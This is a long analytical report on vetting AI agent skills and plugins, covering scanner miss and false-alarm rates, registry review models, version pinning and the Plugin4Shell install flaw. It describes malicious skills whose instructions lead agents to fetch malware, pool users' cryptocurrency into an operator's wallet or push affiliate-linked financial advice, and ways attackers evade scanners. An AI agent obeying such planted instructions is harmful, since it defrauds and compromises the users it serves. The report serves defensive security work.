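A test takes about 153 seconds per skill, while the file scanner in the same comparison takes 21. At ClawHub's average net growth of 350 skills a day, testing would take about 15 hours of machine time daily, not counting updates. Testing all 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' collection would take 174 days on one machine, or about three days on 60. This is expensive for a volunteer project, but a large company could easily afford it.

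Running a skill takes more computation than scanning its files, which affects the order of the stages. Liu and colleagues sensibly used file rules to choose which skills to run, which let them process the whole collection in about 72 hours on one server. But a disguised skill that passes the rules never reaches the sandbox that might catch it. *Cloak and Detonate* recommends keeping file scanners as a lightweight first filter without treating a pass as proof that a skill is trustworthy. A registry could reject obvious malware with rules and still run everything that remains, or at least a random sample of it.

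### What no general check can do

Better tools would raise detection rates, but no tool can judge every program correctly. Two results from the theory of computation explain why.

Henry Gordon Rice published the more general result in 1953. Every program computes a function, meaning its output for every input on which it stops. Take any property that some programs' functions have and others lack. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its function has that property. The property must concern what the program computes, not how its code is written. If we count a program's actions as part of its output, "sends out the password file on some input" is such a property.

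Fred Cohen's result, from a 1987 paper on computer viruses, is easier to prove. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a detector correctly classifies every program as "virus" or "not a virus". An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus". If the detector returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector returns "not a virus", the program infects others, so it is a virus. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist.

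Both results apply only to a single procedure that must be right about every program. A reviewer may still be able to prove that one particular script, such as a 40-line extract.py, never opens a network connection.

A registry can use automatic checks that err only on the side of caution. For example, it could accept a script only if it uses functions from an approved list, none of which opens a connection, and avoids every feature that turns text into new code while the script runs. Every accepted script would then stay off the network, provided that the approved functions behave as documented. Computer scientists call such a check sound. It would also reject many harmless scripts, including any PDF tool that relied on an unlisted library. Rice's theorem makes some wrongful rejections unavoidable, but a registry may find them acceptable.

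Another way around the problem is to restrict the language extensions are written in. If developers had to build extensions from ten fixed operations and could not add more, a reviewer could list everything an extension might do by reading it. If the language also limited running time and the amount of data, a checker could in principle try every case. The old ChatGPT plugins, with their fixed lists of operations, were partly like this, but reviewers could not see the code behind those operations.

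Rice's theorem does not apply to questions about the text of a program, such as whether its bytes match a hash, or to questions about what the program does within a time limit. A trial run can establish whether a script contacts a server within 60 seconds on a given input in a given container. The theorem becomes relevant only when someone treats that result as true of every input and all later times.

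### Why instructions are harder than code

A sound check of code depends on the definition of the programming language. Python's definition fixes what each statement can do, so an analyst can work out a set of possible actions that is certain to include the real ones, though it may include others. The sentences in SKILL.md have no such definition. Given the instruction "Back up the user's work before you begin", one agent might copy a file into the next folder and another might upload it.

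In a narrow sense, a language model is also a program whose output is fully determined by its weights, its input and the random choices made during generation. A reviewer rarely has all of these, because the model, the user's request and the other text in the session vary.

The trial runs described above each test a skill with one agent. SkillDetonate's agent used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while Truong-Le and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and told it to refuse and record dangerous steps. A careful model can make a malicious skill look safer in review than it will be in use, because the agent on a user's computer may follow instructions that the review agent refused. Truong-Le and colleagues partly correct for this by counting a dangerous instruction as evidence if they can trace it to the skill's own files, even when the agent refused to follow it.

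It helps to run tests repeatedly, with several models and varied requests. *Cloak and Detonate* suggests training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, so that a test covers branches an ordinary agent would skip. Nobody has shown that such an agent would cover every branch. The only assumption certain to be safe is that a skill's prose might lead the agent to do anything the host permits. A registry that applied this assumption strictly would have to reject every skill meant for a host without a sandbox, so registries that want to list skills at all must accept evidence that falls short of proof.

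### Five skills that ClawHub's checks did not block

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five skills that ClawHub had not blocked. At the time, ClawHub relied mainly on two automated services: VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus products, and ClawScan, OpenClaw's own code analysis. The five skills show that these checks failed, but Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so the failure rate is unknown. Unit 42's parent company also advertises its own protection in the article that reports the findings.

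Two of the skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets, and delivered password-stealing malware to Macs. Both used the same kind of fake "prerequisite" as the ClawHavoc skills, but with new servers and different malware. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. The ClawHavoc pattern had by then been public for more than three months, so the audit failed to catch a known kind of attack, which fixed rules should handle well.

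A third skill, omnicogg, carried malware from the earlier wave. VirusTotal returned a clean result, probably because many scanners don't process files like the one that held the attack. A result of "unknown" would have been more accurate. The security company JFrog had publicly described omnicogg in March, but the skill was still available in mid-May.

The other two contained no malware in the usual sense. The skill letssendit directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator would buy first, at the lowest price, and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

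The skill money-radar offered advice on brokers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used the skill, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Every product had an affiliate link, which earns the publisher a commission, and the skill's instructions required the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time, which would change what agents recommended even after people had installed the skill.

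A malware test would find nothing in money-radar, because the skill did not need to steal a password or damage a file, and the agent followed its instructions. Many comparison websites also depend on affiliate links, and some of them give good advice. Unit 42 calls the skill malicious because it sent all its financial recommendations through affiliate links, and because the website had appeared in earlier attacks. The second reason would not help a reviewer assess a similar skill that used a website with no such history.

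A registry needs a written standard of acceptable conduct to decide such cases consistently. The standard might require publishers to disclose, on the listing and in every answer, that they earn money from a recommendation. It might forbid ranking products by commission, or require the product list to be part of the reviewed package. Reasonable registries could set different rules, but without any rules a reviewer can only ask whether the skill is malware, and money-radar probably is not.

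Xiong and Zhang wrote such a standard for reviewers labelling ClawHub skills. Reviewers were to flag any definite concern that warranted human review, including concerns about privacy or money, and to leave a skill unflagged if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate. Access to sensitive things alone was not enough for a flag. A separate label covered cases with too little readable evidence to decide.

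Apple's reviewers also spend much of their effort on problems other than malware. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 1,354,418 rejections that year for performance, 495,673 for legal problems, 415,532 for design and 151,159 for safety, a category that covers more than malware. These numbers overlap because one submission can break several rules.

OpenClaw deleted the five ClawHub skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

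### Open listing, mandatory review and curated catalogues

A registry must also decide how much of its catalogue to review, and whether authors or users bear the delay. The main options are to list everything and scan it later, review every submission before listing it, or list only a small selection.

| | Open listing with later scanning | Mandatory review | Small curated catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
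| Coverage | Nearly everything that people upload, as far as the scanners can read it | Everything in the store | Only the chosen extensions |
| Delay | Almost none for authors; users are exposed until a scan or report leads to removal | Authors wait for each version | Authors may wait indefinitely; updates depend on the curators |
| Cost | Mostly machine time, plus harm to early users | Staff and machines in proportion to submissions | High per extension, low in total |
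| Who is excluded | Few people, until after the event | Those who fail identity checks or break the store's rules | Nearly everyone, especially unknown authors |

ClawHub was close to the open model during Unit 42's study. The main advantage of this model is that a newcomer can publish a useful skill the same day. But removal comes too late for anyone who has already installed a bad one. Liu and colleagues report that the malicious skills in their study went undetected for three months, during which users could not tell them from harmless ones.

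Mobile app stores offer the best-documented test of mandatory review. Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244, or 23%. In 2024, it reviewed more than 7.7 million and rejected over 1.9 million (Apple, 2025). The 2025 volume was about 175,000 submissions a week, roughly 70 times ClawHub's average net growth in the spring, so reviewing every new skill is possible in principle. However, Apple can pay for review from developer fees and commissions, and a registry of free skills may have no comparable income.

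Apple reports in *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) that in 2025 its review rejected more than 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features and over 371,000 for copying other apps, spamming or misleading users. Apple also refused more than 138,000 developer enrolments, which makes a new identity harder to get than on a registry that requires only a week-old account.

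These are Apple's own numbers, from material promoting the store, and they count only what Apple caught, so they can't show how many bad apps remain. In 2025, Apple removed 90,608 apps from the store for fraud and nearly 59,000 for changing their behaviour after approval, a problem that reviewing one version cannot solve. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) says deceptive apps still sometimes get past the review.

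Browser extensions are a closer comparison because they too are small add-ons that run inside a trusted program. Google reviews extensions before publishing them in the Chrome Web Store, but the studies that Liu and colleagues cite suggest that serious problems got through or went unrepaired. In 2022, Eriksson, Picazo-Sanchez and Sabelfeld reported finding 4,410 extensions that stole search queries. In 2024, Hsu, Tran and Fass reported that 60% of Chrome extensions had never been updated, and that half of the vulnerable ones remained unrepaired two years after their flaws became known. These figures are older than Apple's and measure different things, so they don't show which company's review works better.

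Mandatory review also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected, about 18% of the year's rejections. Some had faults that their developers fixed, and others may have been rejected by mistake. Developers appealed 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple says the number is low because most appeals concern apps it removed for illegality or fraud, but Apple decides both the removals and the appeals. On a skill registry, developers of security tools are probably most at risk of wrongful rejection, since their harmless skills made up much of what Liu and colleagues' trial runs had flagged.

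Governments can also use a central reviewer to get software removed. Apple removed 2,045 apps from national stores after government demands in 2025, including 1,213 at Russia's request. An open registry can receive such demands too, but a company that approves every app already has the staff and procedures to carry them out.

A small catalogue keeps review manageable by leaving most extensions out. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), by Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, gives as examples NVIDIA's catalogue of verified skills and the registry of the company Tessl, whose skills Snyk scans. Curators who handle a few hundred skills can read every line, try each skill on several models and know who wrote it. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites a count of 238,180 unique skills across three platforms and GitHub in March 2026, so even a catalogue of a thousand would cover less than 0.5% of them. A company can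 tell its staff to use only skills from the catalogue. A private user who needs something else will probably install it from an open registry and get no benefit from the curators' work.

Catalogues also don't share their results automatically. A user who installs skills from three catalogues must consult three sets of checks, and skills from elsewhere get none of this screening. Gandhi and colleagues propose a common marketplace, run by a neutral party, that would apply the same automated checks to each version from every participating source and show what the checks had covered. This would spread the cost further, but somebody would still have to pay for it and decide what conduct to allow. It would also leave combinations of skills unchecked. A skill that reads private notes and another that posts to a public website may each pass review and still expose the notes when one agent uses both.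 Gandhi and colleagues therefore want the host to also check the whole installed set.

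## Working out what a scanner's pass or flag is worth

Open registries leave most of their checking to scanners, so the verdict a user sees on a listing is usually a scanner's. The worth of that verdict depends on the scanner's miss rate (the share of malicious skills it lets through), its false positive rate (the share of harmless skills it flags) and how common malicious skills are on the registry. Researchers have measured error rates on test sets but have only rough estimates of how common malicious skills are.

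### Six scanners on the same skills

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Only 243 of the malicious skills came from public registries, and other researchers had written the rest as test cases. Public registries use four of the scanners: ClawHub's own rule engine, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's skill-scanner. No registry in the study uses the other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, but the researchers included them because both had done better than registry scanners in earlier tests. ClawHub's engine and skillscan-security apply only fixed rules. The other four scanners can have a language model read the skill, and the researchers tried each of them with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

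Most scanners return a list of findings, each with a severity, so somebody has to decide which findings justify blocking a skill. Cisco's skill-scanner blocks a skill if any finding is rated high or critical. SkillSpector adds up severity scores and blocks above a set total. AI-Infra-Guard gives a safety score out of 100 but no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues treated a score of 60 or less as a block. skill-vetter is a skill that gives a coding agent a checklist, and the agent writes the verdict. Applying a different rule to the same findings would have changed the error rates.

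| Scanner and model | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |
| Cisco skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| SkillSpector, Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's rule engine | 92.6% | 0% |

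Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best overall result, missing 62 malicious skills and flagging 37 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner did best among those that registries use. It missed slightly fewer malicious skills than skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 but flagged nearly three times as many harmless ones. Using a more expensive model did not reliably improve results. Skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 cost about 51 cents per skill, compared with roughly a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6, and flagged almost five times as many harmless skills.

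### Where the errors came from

Yang and colleagues read up to three findings behind each false positive, 2,790 in all. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data that the skill had a good reason to use. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user, because the skill sent an access key to the ClawCall service, which had issued the key. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, but usually no attacker could control the input. In 6%, the scanner could not inspect part of the skill and counted that against the skill.

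Scanners missed attacks for different reasons. Those with fixed rules mostly failed to recognise the attack, especially when it consisted of ordinary prose telling someone to download and run a program. Those with a language model often recognised the attack but let the skill through anyway, which accounted for 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In 92 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across its runs with the three models, the agent noticed malicious instructions but dismissed them because the package contained no code to carry them out. An agent that reasons this way would pass any skill that directs people to malware stored elsewhere.

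Some of the passes were for text that the scanner's model never received. Cisco's scanner leaves content above a size limit out of what it sends to its model, and the instructions exceeded that limit in 39 of the 66 cases where neither the scanner's rules nor its model reported the attack.

A model-based scanner can also return different verdicts on the same files. When the researchers ran each scanner three times with Qwen3.6 on one collection of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of them, SkillSpector on 57.4% and skill-vetter on 33.3%. Overall accuracy barely moved for most scanners, because changes in one direction offset changes in the other. But a scanner that passed a skill with changing verdicts could have flagged it on another run, which gives an advantage to a publisher who can resubmit a skill until it passes.

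### Disputes over labels

All these error rates depend on the test skills being labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues rechecked the labels of the skills taken from registries, and called a skill malicious only if it showed an intent to compromise the user. They accepted 95 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious in their study of 98,380 skills. They judged another 34 harmless and excluded the remaining 28, which either did something risky for a legitimate purpose or had unclear intent.

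The original reviewers weren't necessarily wrong in all 62 cases. Liu and colleagues had logs from trial runs as well as the files, while Yang and colleagues mention only the files. The two teams may also have defined "malicious" differently. A skill that uploads a user's documents to an undisclosed server is harmful even if its author was only careless, but a standard based on intent wouldn't count it as malicious in that case.

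Relabelling can greatly change a scanner's measured accuracy, because a scanner that flags a relabelled skill gets credit under the old label and a false positive under the new one. Direct contradictions between collections seem rare. *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged 13 public sources and found 34 skills that one source called malicious and another called harmless, compared with 9,740 that it kept. However, several of the sources contain only malicious skills, which limited the chances of finding such conflicts.

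### Turning error rates into the value of a verdict

Let *p* be the share of skills that are malicious, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate. Out of all skills, a scanner correctly flags a share *p*(1 − *m*) and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged skill is malicious:

P(malicious | flag) = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

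The chance that a skill is malicious despite a pass is:

P(malicious | pass) = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

This example applies skill-vetter's rates with Qwen3.6 (*m* = 0.070, *f* = 0.063) to two imaginary registries of 100,000 skills each. One has 160 malicious skills, about the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed. In the other, 12% are malicious, the share Koi reported on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

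| | 160 malicious skills | 12,000 malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious and flagged | 149 | 11,160 |
| Malicious but passed | 11 | 840 |
| Harmless but flagged | 6,290 | 5,544 |
| Harmless and passed | 93,550 | 82,456 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2.3% | 67% |
| Share of passes that are malicious | 0.012% | 1.0% |

The scanner is equally accurate on both registries: a flag multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by about 15 (0.93 divided by 0.063), and a pass divides them by about 13. But when malicious skills are rare, even a small error rate on the many harmless ones produces far more false alarms than there are malicious skills. On the first registry, about 42 of every 43 flags are wrong.

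A pass on the first registry looks very reassuring, since only about one passed skill in 8,350 is malicious. That rate is low mostly because malicious skills are rare there. Even without a scan, a skill picked at random would have only a one in 625 chance of being malicious. On the second registry, about one passed skill in 99 is malicious, so a user who installed 20 passed skills at random would have nearly a one in five chance of installing at least one malicious skill.

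Some scanners' flags are useful evidence even though their passes are nearly worthless. In the tests for *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal flagged only 4 of 4,000 harmless skills but missed 78.4% of the malicious ones. At those rates, about 26% of the skills it flagged on the first registry would be malicious, more than ten times skill-vetter's share. But 0.126% of the skills it passed would also be malicious, hardly better than the 0.16% among unscanned skills.

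Skill-vetter's false positive rate would have to fall from 6.3% to about 0.15% for half of its flags on the first registry to be right. A test with 591 harmless skills is too small to confirm a rate that low. ClawHub's rule engine flagged none of the 591, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.5%. At that rate, it would raise around 500 false alarms on the first registry while catching 12 malicious skills.

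### Why the figures are only illustrations

Error rates from one test set often don't carry over to another. Yang and colleagues also ran skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 on a collection they had not used before, which contained 154 malicious and 112 harmless skills. It missed 109 of the malicious skills on average, or 71%, although it flagged fewer than two of the harmless ones. At that miss rate, 114 of the 160 malicious skills on the first registry would pass, rather than 11.

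The false positive rate of Cisco's scanner varies widely between tests. With a language model, it flagged 17% to 18% of harmless skills in Yang and colleagues' tests, but 40 of 60 in Truong-Le and colleagues'. Both teams counted a skill as flagged if the scanner's own verdict was "not safe". Text classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, have a similar problem. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their strongest classifier on skills from sources missing from its training data, it caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones.

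A scanner can also have a low false positive rate because it rarely flags anything. *SkillGate* (2026), which presents a scanner and compares it with competitors, reports that one competitor, when set to block only on critical findings, flagged just 0.73% of harmless files but missed 82% of malicious ones. Anyone reading a vendor's false positive rate should therefore look for the miss rate at the same setting.

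The share of malicious skills could be higher than Liu and colleagues' count of 157 implies, because that count was a minimum. It could also be lower. If only the 95 that Yang and colleagues accepted were malicious, the share would be just under 0.1%, and about 1.4% of skill-vetter's flags would be correct. The 12% figure comes from an audit during an attack, so the usual share is probably lower.

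The calculation also assumes that attackers write malicious skills without regard to the scanner. Yang and colleagues could study their six scanners because the source code is public, so an attacker can also run them and publish only the skills that pass. Those scanners could miss close to 100% of such an attacker's skills, whatever their miss rate on a test set.

### When scanners disagree

Many registries run several scanners, and the results rarely match. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners on ClawHub: one based on a language model, one that applies fixed rules to code and text, and VirusTotal. Of the 61,990 listings that all three covered in June 2026, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, or 39%. All three flagged only 446. The model-based scanner flagged 15,874 that neither of the others did. Most flags meant "suspicious", not "malicious", and the model-based scanner labelled only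 one listing "malicious".

Other registries show the same pattern. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked at 27,111 skills from the registry Skills.sh that five scanners had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and 33 were flagged by all five.

A registry with three scanners could block a skill if any of them flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do. If each scanner had skill-vetter's error rates and they made their mistakes independently, requiring at least two flags would miss 1.4% of malicious skills and block 1.1% of harmless ones. Both rates are far lower than those of any one scanner alone.

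In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) provide enough detail to compare this with real scanners. They work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they report on their own registry and, in SkillSpector's case, their own scanner. Their data cover 67,453 skills from 31 May 2026, with results from VirusTotal, fixed-rule analysis and SkillSpector. ClawHub's automated review called 206 of them malicious. The last column of the table shows how many of those 206 each rule would have blocked. The upper limits follow from the published totals for each scanner.

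| Block a skill if | Missed, if errors were independent | Harmless flagged, if errors were independent | Skills blocked on ClawHub | Of the 206 called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any scanner flags it | 0.03% | 17.7% | 35,600 (52.8%) | 156 |
| At least two flag it | 1.4% | 1.1% | 6,447 (9.6%) | At most 34 |
| All three flag it | 19.6% | 0.03% | 468 (0.7%) | At most 14 |

The majority rule fails badly here because the three scanners look for different things. If only one scanner can detect a certain kind of attack, the other two will outvote it. VirusTotal, which searches for known malware, flagged 150 of the 206. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them but 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub labeled suspicious, because it looks for instructions and permissions that could put a user at risk.

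Blocking on any flag would have caught more malicious skills than any other rule, but it would also have removed more than half the registry, including 15,273 skills that ClawHub had reviewed and judged clean. It would still have missed 50 of the 206 malicious skills. ClawHub had judged those 50 malicious on other grounds, such as where they came from. A rule suited to these scanners would treat them separately, for example by blocking on a malware match and having a person check SkillSpector's warnings.

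The 206 verdicts are an unreliable standard for judging the scanners, because a language model produced them using the three scanners' results as part of its evidence. Koc and colleagues plan to have people label a sample later. The malicious group also includes tools that break the registry's policy without attacking whoever installs them, such as a browser skill that promoted ways to get past bot checks.

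Xiong and Zhang did use human judgement, on a much smaller scale. They needed skills whose files they could reproduce exactly, so they kept only those whose latest version matched a copy archived in March, which left 276 of 61,990 listings. From these they drew 80 skills that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two annotators, with five and seven years of experience, labelled all 180 without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, they decided that 69 should be flagged.

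When the results are weighted to represent all 276 skills, the model-based scanner flagged 61.06% of the skills that deserved a flag, compared with 25.11% for VirusTotal and 21.67% for fixed-rule analysis. The annotators' judgements imply that 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged also deserved a flag.

These results are less bad than they sound, because the annotators' standard also covered privacy and financial concerns, most of which an antivirus service is not designed to find. The pool also excluded every skill that had appeared or changed since March, so it cannot represent the whole registry. Still, the audit shows that agreement among the scanners was a poor predictor of the annotators' judgement, even when all three rated a skill clean.

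### What happened when people checked the flags

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious in the context of the projects they came from. A skill that runs shell commands may look alarming alone but make sense inside a project for managing servers. They started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based analysis had flagged, left out ClawHub because its skills have no linked repository, and examined 2,887 skill-repository pairs. For each pair, a language model assessed whether the skill fitted the repository's documentation and code, and whether the repository itself looked malicious. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

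This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, but 0.52% is not a measured share of malicious skills. The model received at most 200 lines from the documentation and skill file, and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the flagged pairs could still be malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a capable attacker could write a repository that makes a malicious skill appear to belong there. An attacker who copies a legitimate project already has that context and doesn't need to write it.

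MalSkills, a scanner that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and code, had a much higher share of correct flags. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. Two of the researchers reviewed every flagged skill, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed 400 (65%) as malicious. The reviewers had developed the tool themselves, and the registries had not yet responded to their reports.

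On the team's test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, 95% of MalSkills' flags were right, compared with 65% across the seven registries. The researchers attribute the drop to the rarity of malicious skills outside the test, and Bayes' rule does predict a drop for that reason. But a prediction based on the test rates would have been far worse than 65%. MalSkills flagged 5 of the 100 harmless test skills, and the same rate across the registries would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, when there were actually 220. The harmless test skills were popular ones from ClawHub, and may have drawn more false alarms because they used powerful functions more often than the average skill. So test rates can make a scanner look worse than it is in practice, as well as better.

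The results also varied by registry. Reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flags (91%) on ClawHub, but only 25 of 97 (26%) on Skills Directory. A user who sees a MalSkills flag would need to know which registry the skill came from to judge how likely the flag is to be correct.

### What scanners are still good for

A scanner can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. On the first imaginary registry, a team that read all 6,439 flagged skills would find 149 of the 160 malicious ones, compared with about ten if it read the same number at random. At ten minutes per skill, the team would need about 1,070 hours to read the flagged skills and nearly 16,700 to read the whole registry. Scanning all 100,000 skills with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6 would cost about $116 at the prices Yang and colleagues report.

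Scanners also make it harder to repeat an attack, because even an attacker who can get around their rules has to do new work for each upload. Wang, Wang and colleagues recovered 597 known malicious uploads from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after exact copies were removed. A registry that had identified each of those 100 once could have blocked the other 497 by comparing hashes, with practically no false alarms. ClawHub's rule engine, which works in a similar way, takes a twentieth of a second per skill. It caught 41% of the malicious skills in one collection from public registries, but none of the 95 from Liu and colleagues' study.

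This supports using scanners to block exact matches with known malware and to decide what people read first, but not showing users every warning as advice. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected. If 0.16% of those skills were malicious, only about one such warning in 290 would concern a malicious skill, even if SkillSpector caught them all. Many of the other warnings may describe real risks, but users who see warnings on nearly half of listings will probably learn to ignore them.

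### What would make a pass checkable

For someone outside the registry to check a "pass", the registry would need to publish:

- the hash of the exact package;
- each scanner's name, version and settings, the language model it used, and the date of the scan;
- the rule that turned findings into a verdict, and the findings themselves, including any that a later stage dismissed;
- every file or passage that the scanner skipped;
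- the result of every run, if a repeated scan can give a different verdict;
- the miss rate and false positive rate at that setting, with the test set and the definition of "malicious" behind them;
- the share of recent flags that people confirmed, and what they found in a random sample of passes.

Koc and colleagues call for future releases of ClawHub's data to include several of these records, among them scanner versions, scan times and the revision of the source. The sample of passes is the only item on the list that can reveal attacks the scanners miss on the registry itself, but it is easy to neglect because nobody complains about a clean result. If malicious skills are rare, reviewers would need a large sample. At a rate of one in 8,350, they would probably find none in a sample of a thousand.

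Publishing the scanner's settings also helps attackers. A registry could keep some rules secret, but an attacker can still upload variations of a skill and see which ones pass, and secrecy prevents honest users from repeating the scan. The three scanners on Skills.sh run only as remote services, so Yang and colleagues could not examine how they reach their verdicts. Users can read the verdicts on the listing but have to trust the companies about how they were produced.

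## Keeping the approved version and the running version the same

A scan or review describes an extension at one moment, but people use the extension later. Suppose a reviewer reads every line of the pdf-processing skill on Monday, tests it and finds nothing wrong, and an agent runs it on Thursday. The finding still holds only if nothing that affects the skill's behaviour has changed since Monday. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It has long caused security bugs in ordinary software, such as when a program checks a file, somebody swaps it, and the program opens the replacement.

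With agent extensions the gap can last for months, and the files are only one of the things that can change during it.

| What can change | Who can change it | Would a hash of the extension's files reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The extension's own files | The publisher, or anyone who takes over the account or repository | Yes, if the host compares the hash |
| Dependencies, meaning other people's packages that the extension needs | The maintainers of those packages | Only if the files contain the packages or list their hashes, and the installer uses that list |
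| Web pages that the extension tells the agent to read | Whoever runs the website | No |
| A remote server that the extension calls | The server's operator | No |
| The host | Its maker, often through automatic updates | No |
| The model | The company that provides it, or a user who switches to another | No |

The last two rows are easy to forget because neither is part of the extension. But a new version of the host may handle a skill's permissions differently, and a new model may follow an instruction that the old one refused. A reviewer who reports a test run should therefore name the host version and the model. Someone who runs a model locally can hash the model file, but a customer of an online service has to rely on the provider's version name.

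### How pinning works

Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version. With a hash, it takes five steps:

1. The reviewer examines a package and computes its hash, *h*₀ = *H*(package).
2. The registry or the user writes *h*₀ into the catalogue entry or settings file. This record is the pin.
3. At installation, the host requests the package that the pin names.
4. The host computes the hash of the package that arrived, *h*₁.
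5. The host installs the package if *h*₁ = *h*₀ and stops if they differ.

Plugin marketplaces often use Git, the version-control system that GitHub and similar sites use, to keep the running version the same as the approved one. Git stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits and identifies each by a 40-character hash that depends on every file in the snapshot. A catalogue can therefore pin a plugin to the approved version by listing that commit's hash.

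A version number gives a weaker guarantee because a user who pins version 1.2.3 relies on the registry to keep serving the same files under that number. Pinning a version is still much better than asking for "latest", which lets the publisher decide when the code changes. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends exact version numbers so that upgrades happen on purpose, after somebody has read the code changes.

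Pins also help people trace a release to its source code. Docker (2025), for example, announced that it had tied every MCP server it builds for its catalogue to a specific commit. But a pinned version still contains any problems the reviewer missed.

### Plugin4Shell

A host can skip steps 4 and 5 without anyone noticing, because installation works just as well without them. In May 2026, AIR found that four major coding agents skipped them: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit but never checked that it had received it. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and published it on 17 September, three months after telling the vendors.

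The flaw let anyone who controlled a plugin's repository make the agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. An attacker could gain that control by publishing a useful plugin and waiting, or by taking over someone else's repository. Reviewers would have found nothing wrong because the commit they read was harmless. Even organisations that followed security advice by reviewing and pinning plugins were exposed.

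Automatic updates made the problem worse. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the unchecked request. According to Help Net Security, when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, malicious code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before and had not clicked on anything since.

The vendors responded differently:

| Agent | Vendor's response | State of the fix |
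|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added the missing check, and AIR verified it on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub said that its own platform blocks the misleading names the attack needs | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not patch it | No fix planned; Google directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

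The technology site Digital Matters compared these claims with the vendors' public pages on 27 September and published the results on 6 October. It found OpenAI's change in the Codex release notes. The nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 do not mention the fix, so the public evidence for that version number is AIR's account of what Anthropic told it. The site found no sign of a Copilot fix, no security advisory from any of the four vendors, and no CVE number (the public identifier security tools use for a known flaw).

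GitHub's reply has some merit, because a Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub is at little risk from this attack. But according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. Some of those sites allow the misleading names. GitHub's documentation had described a pinned Copilot plugin as immune to later changes in the repository, without limiting that promise to plugins hosted on GitHub.

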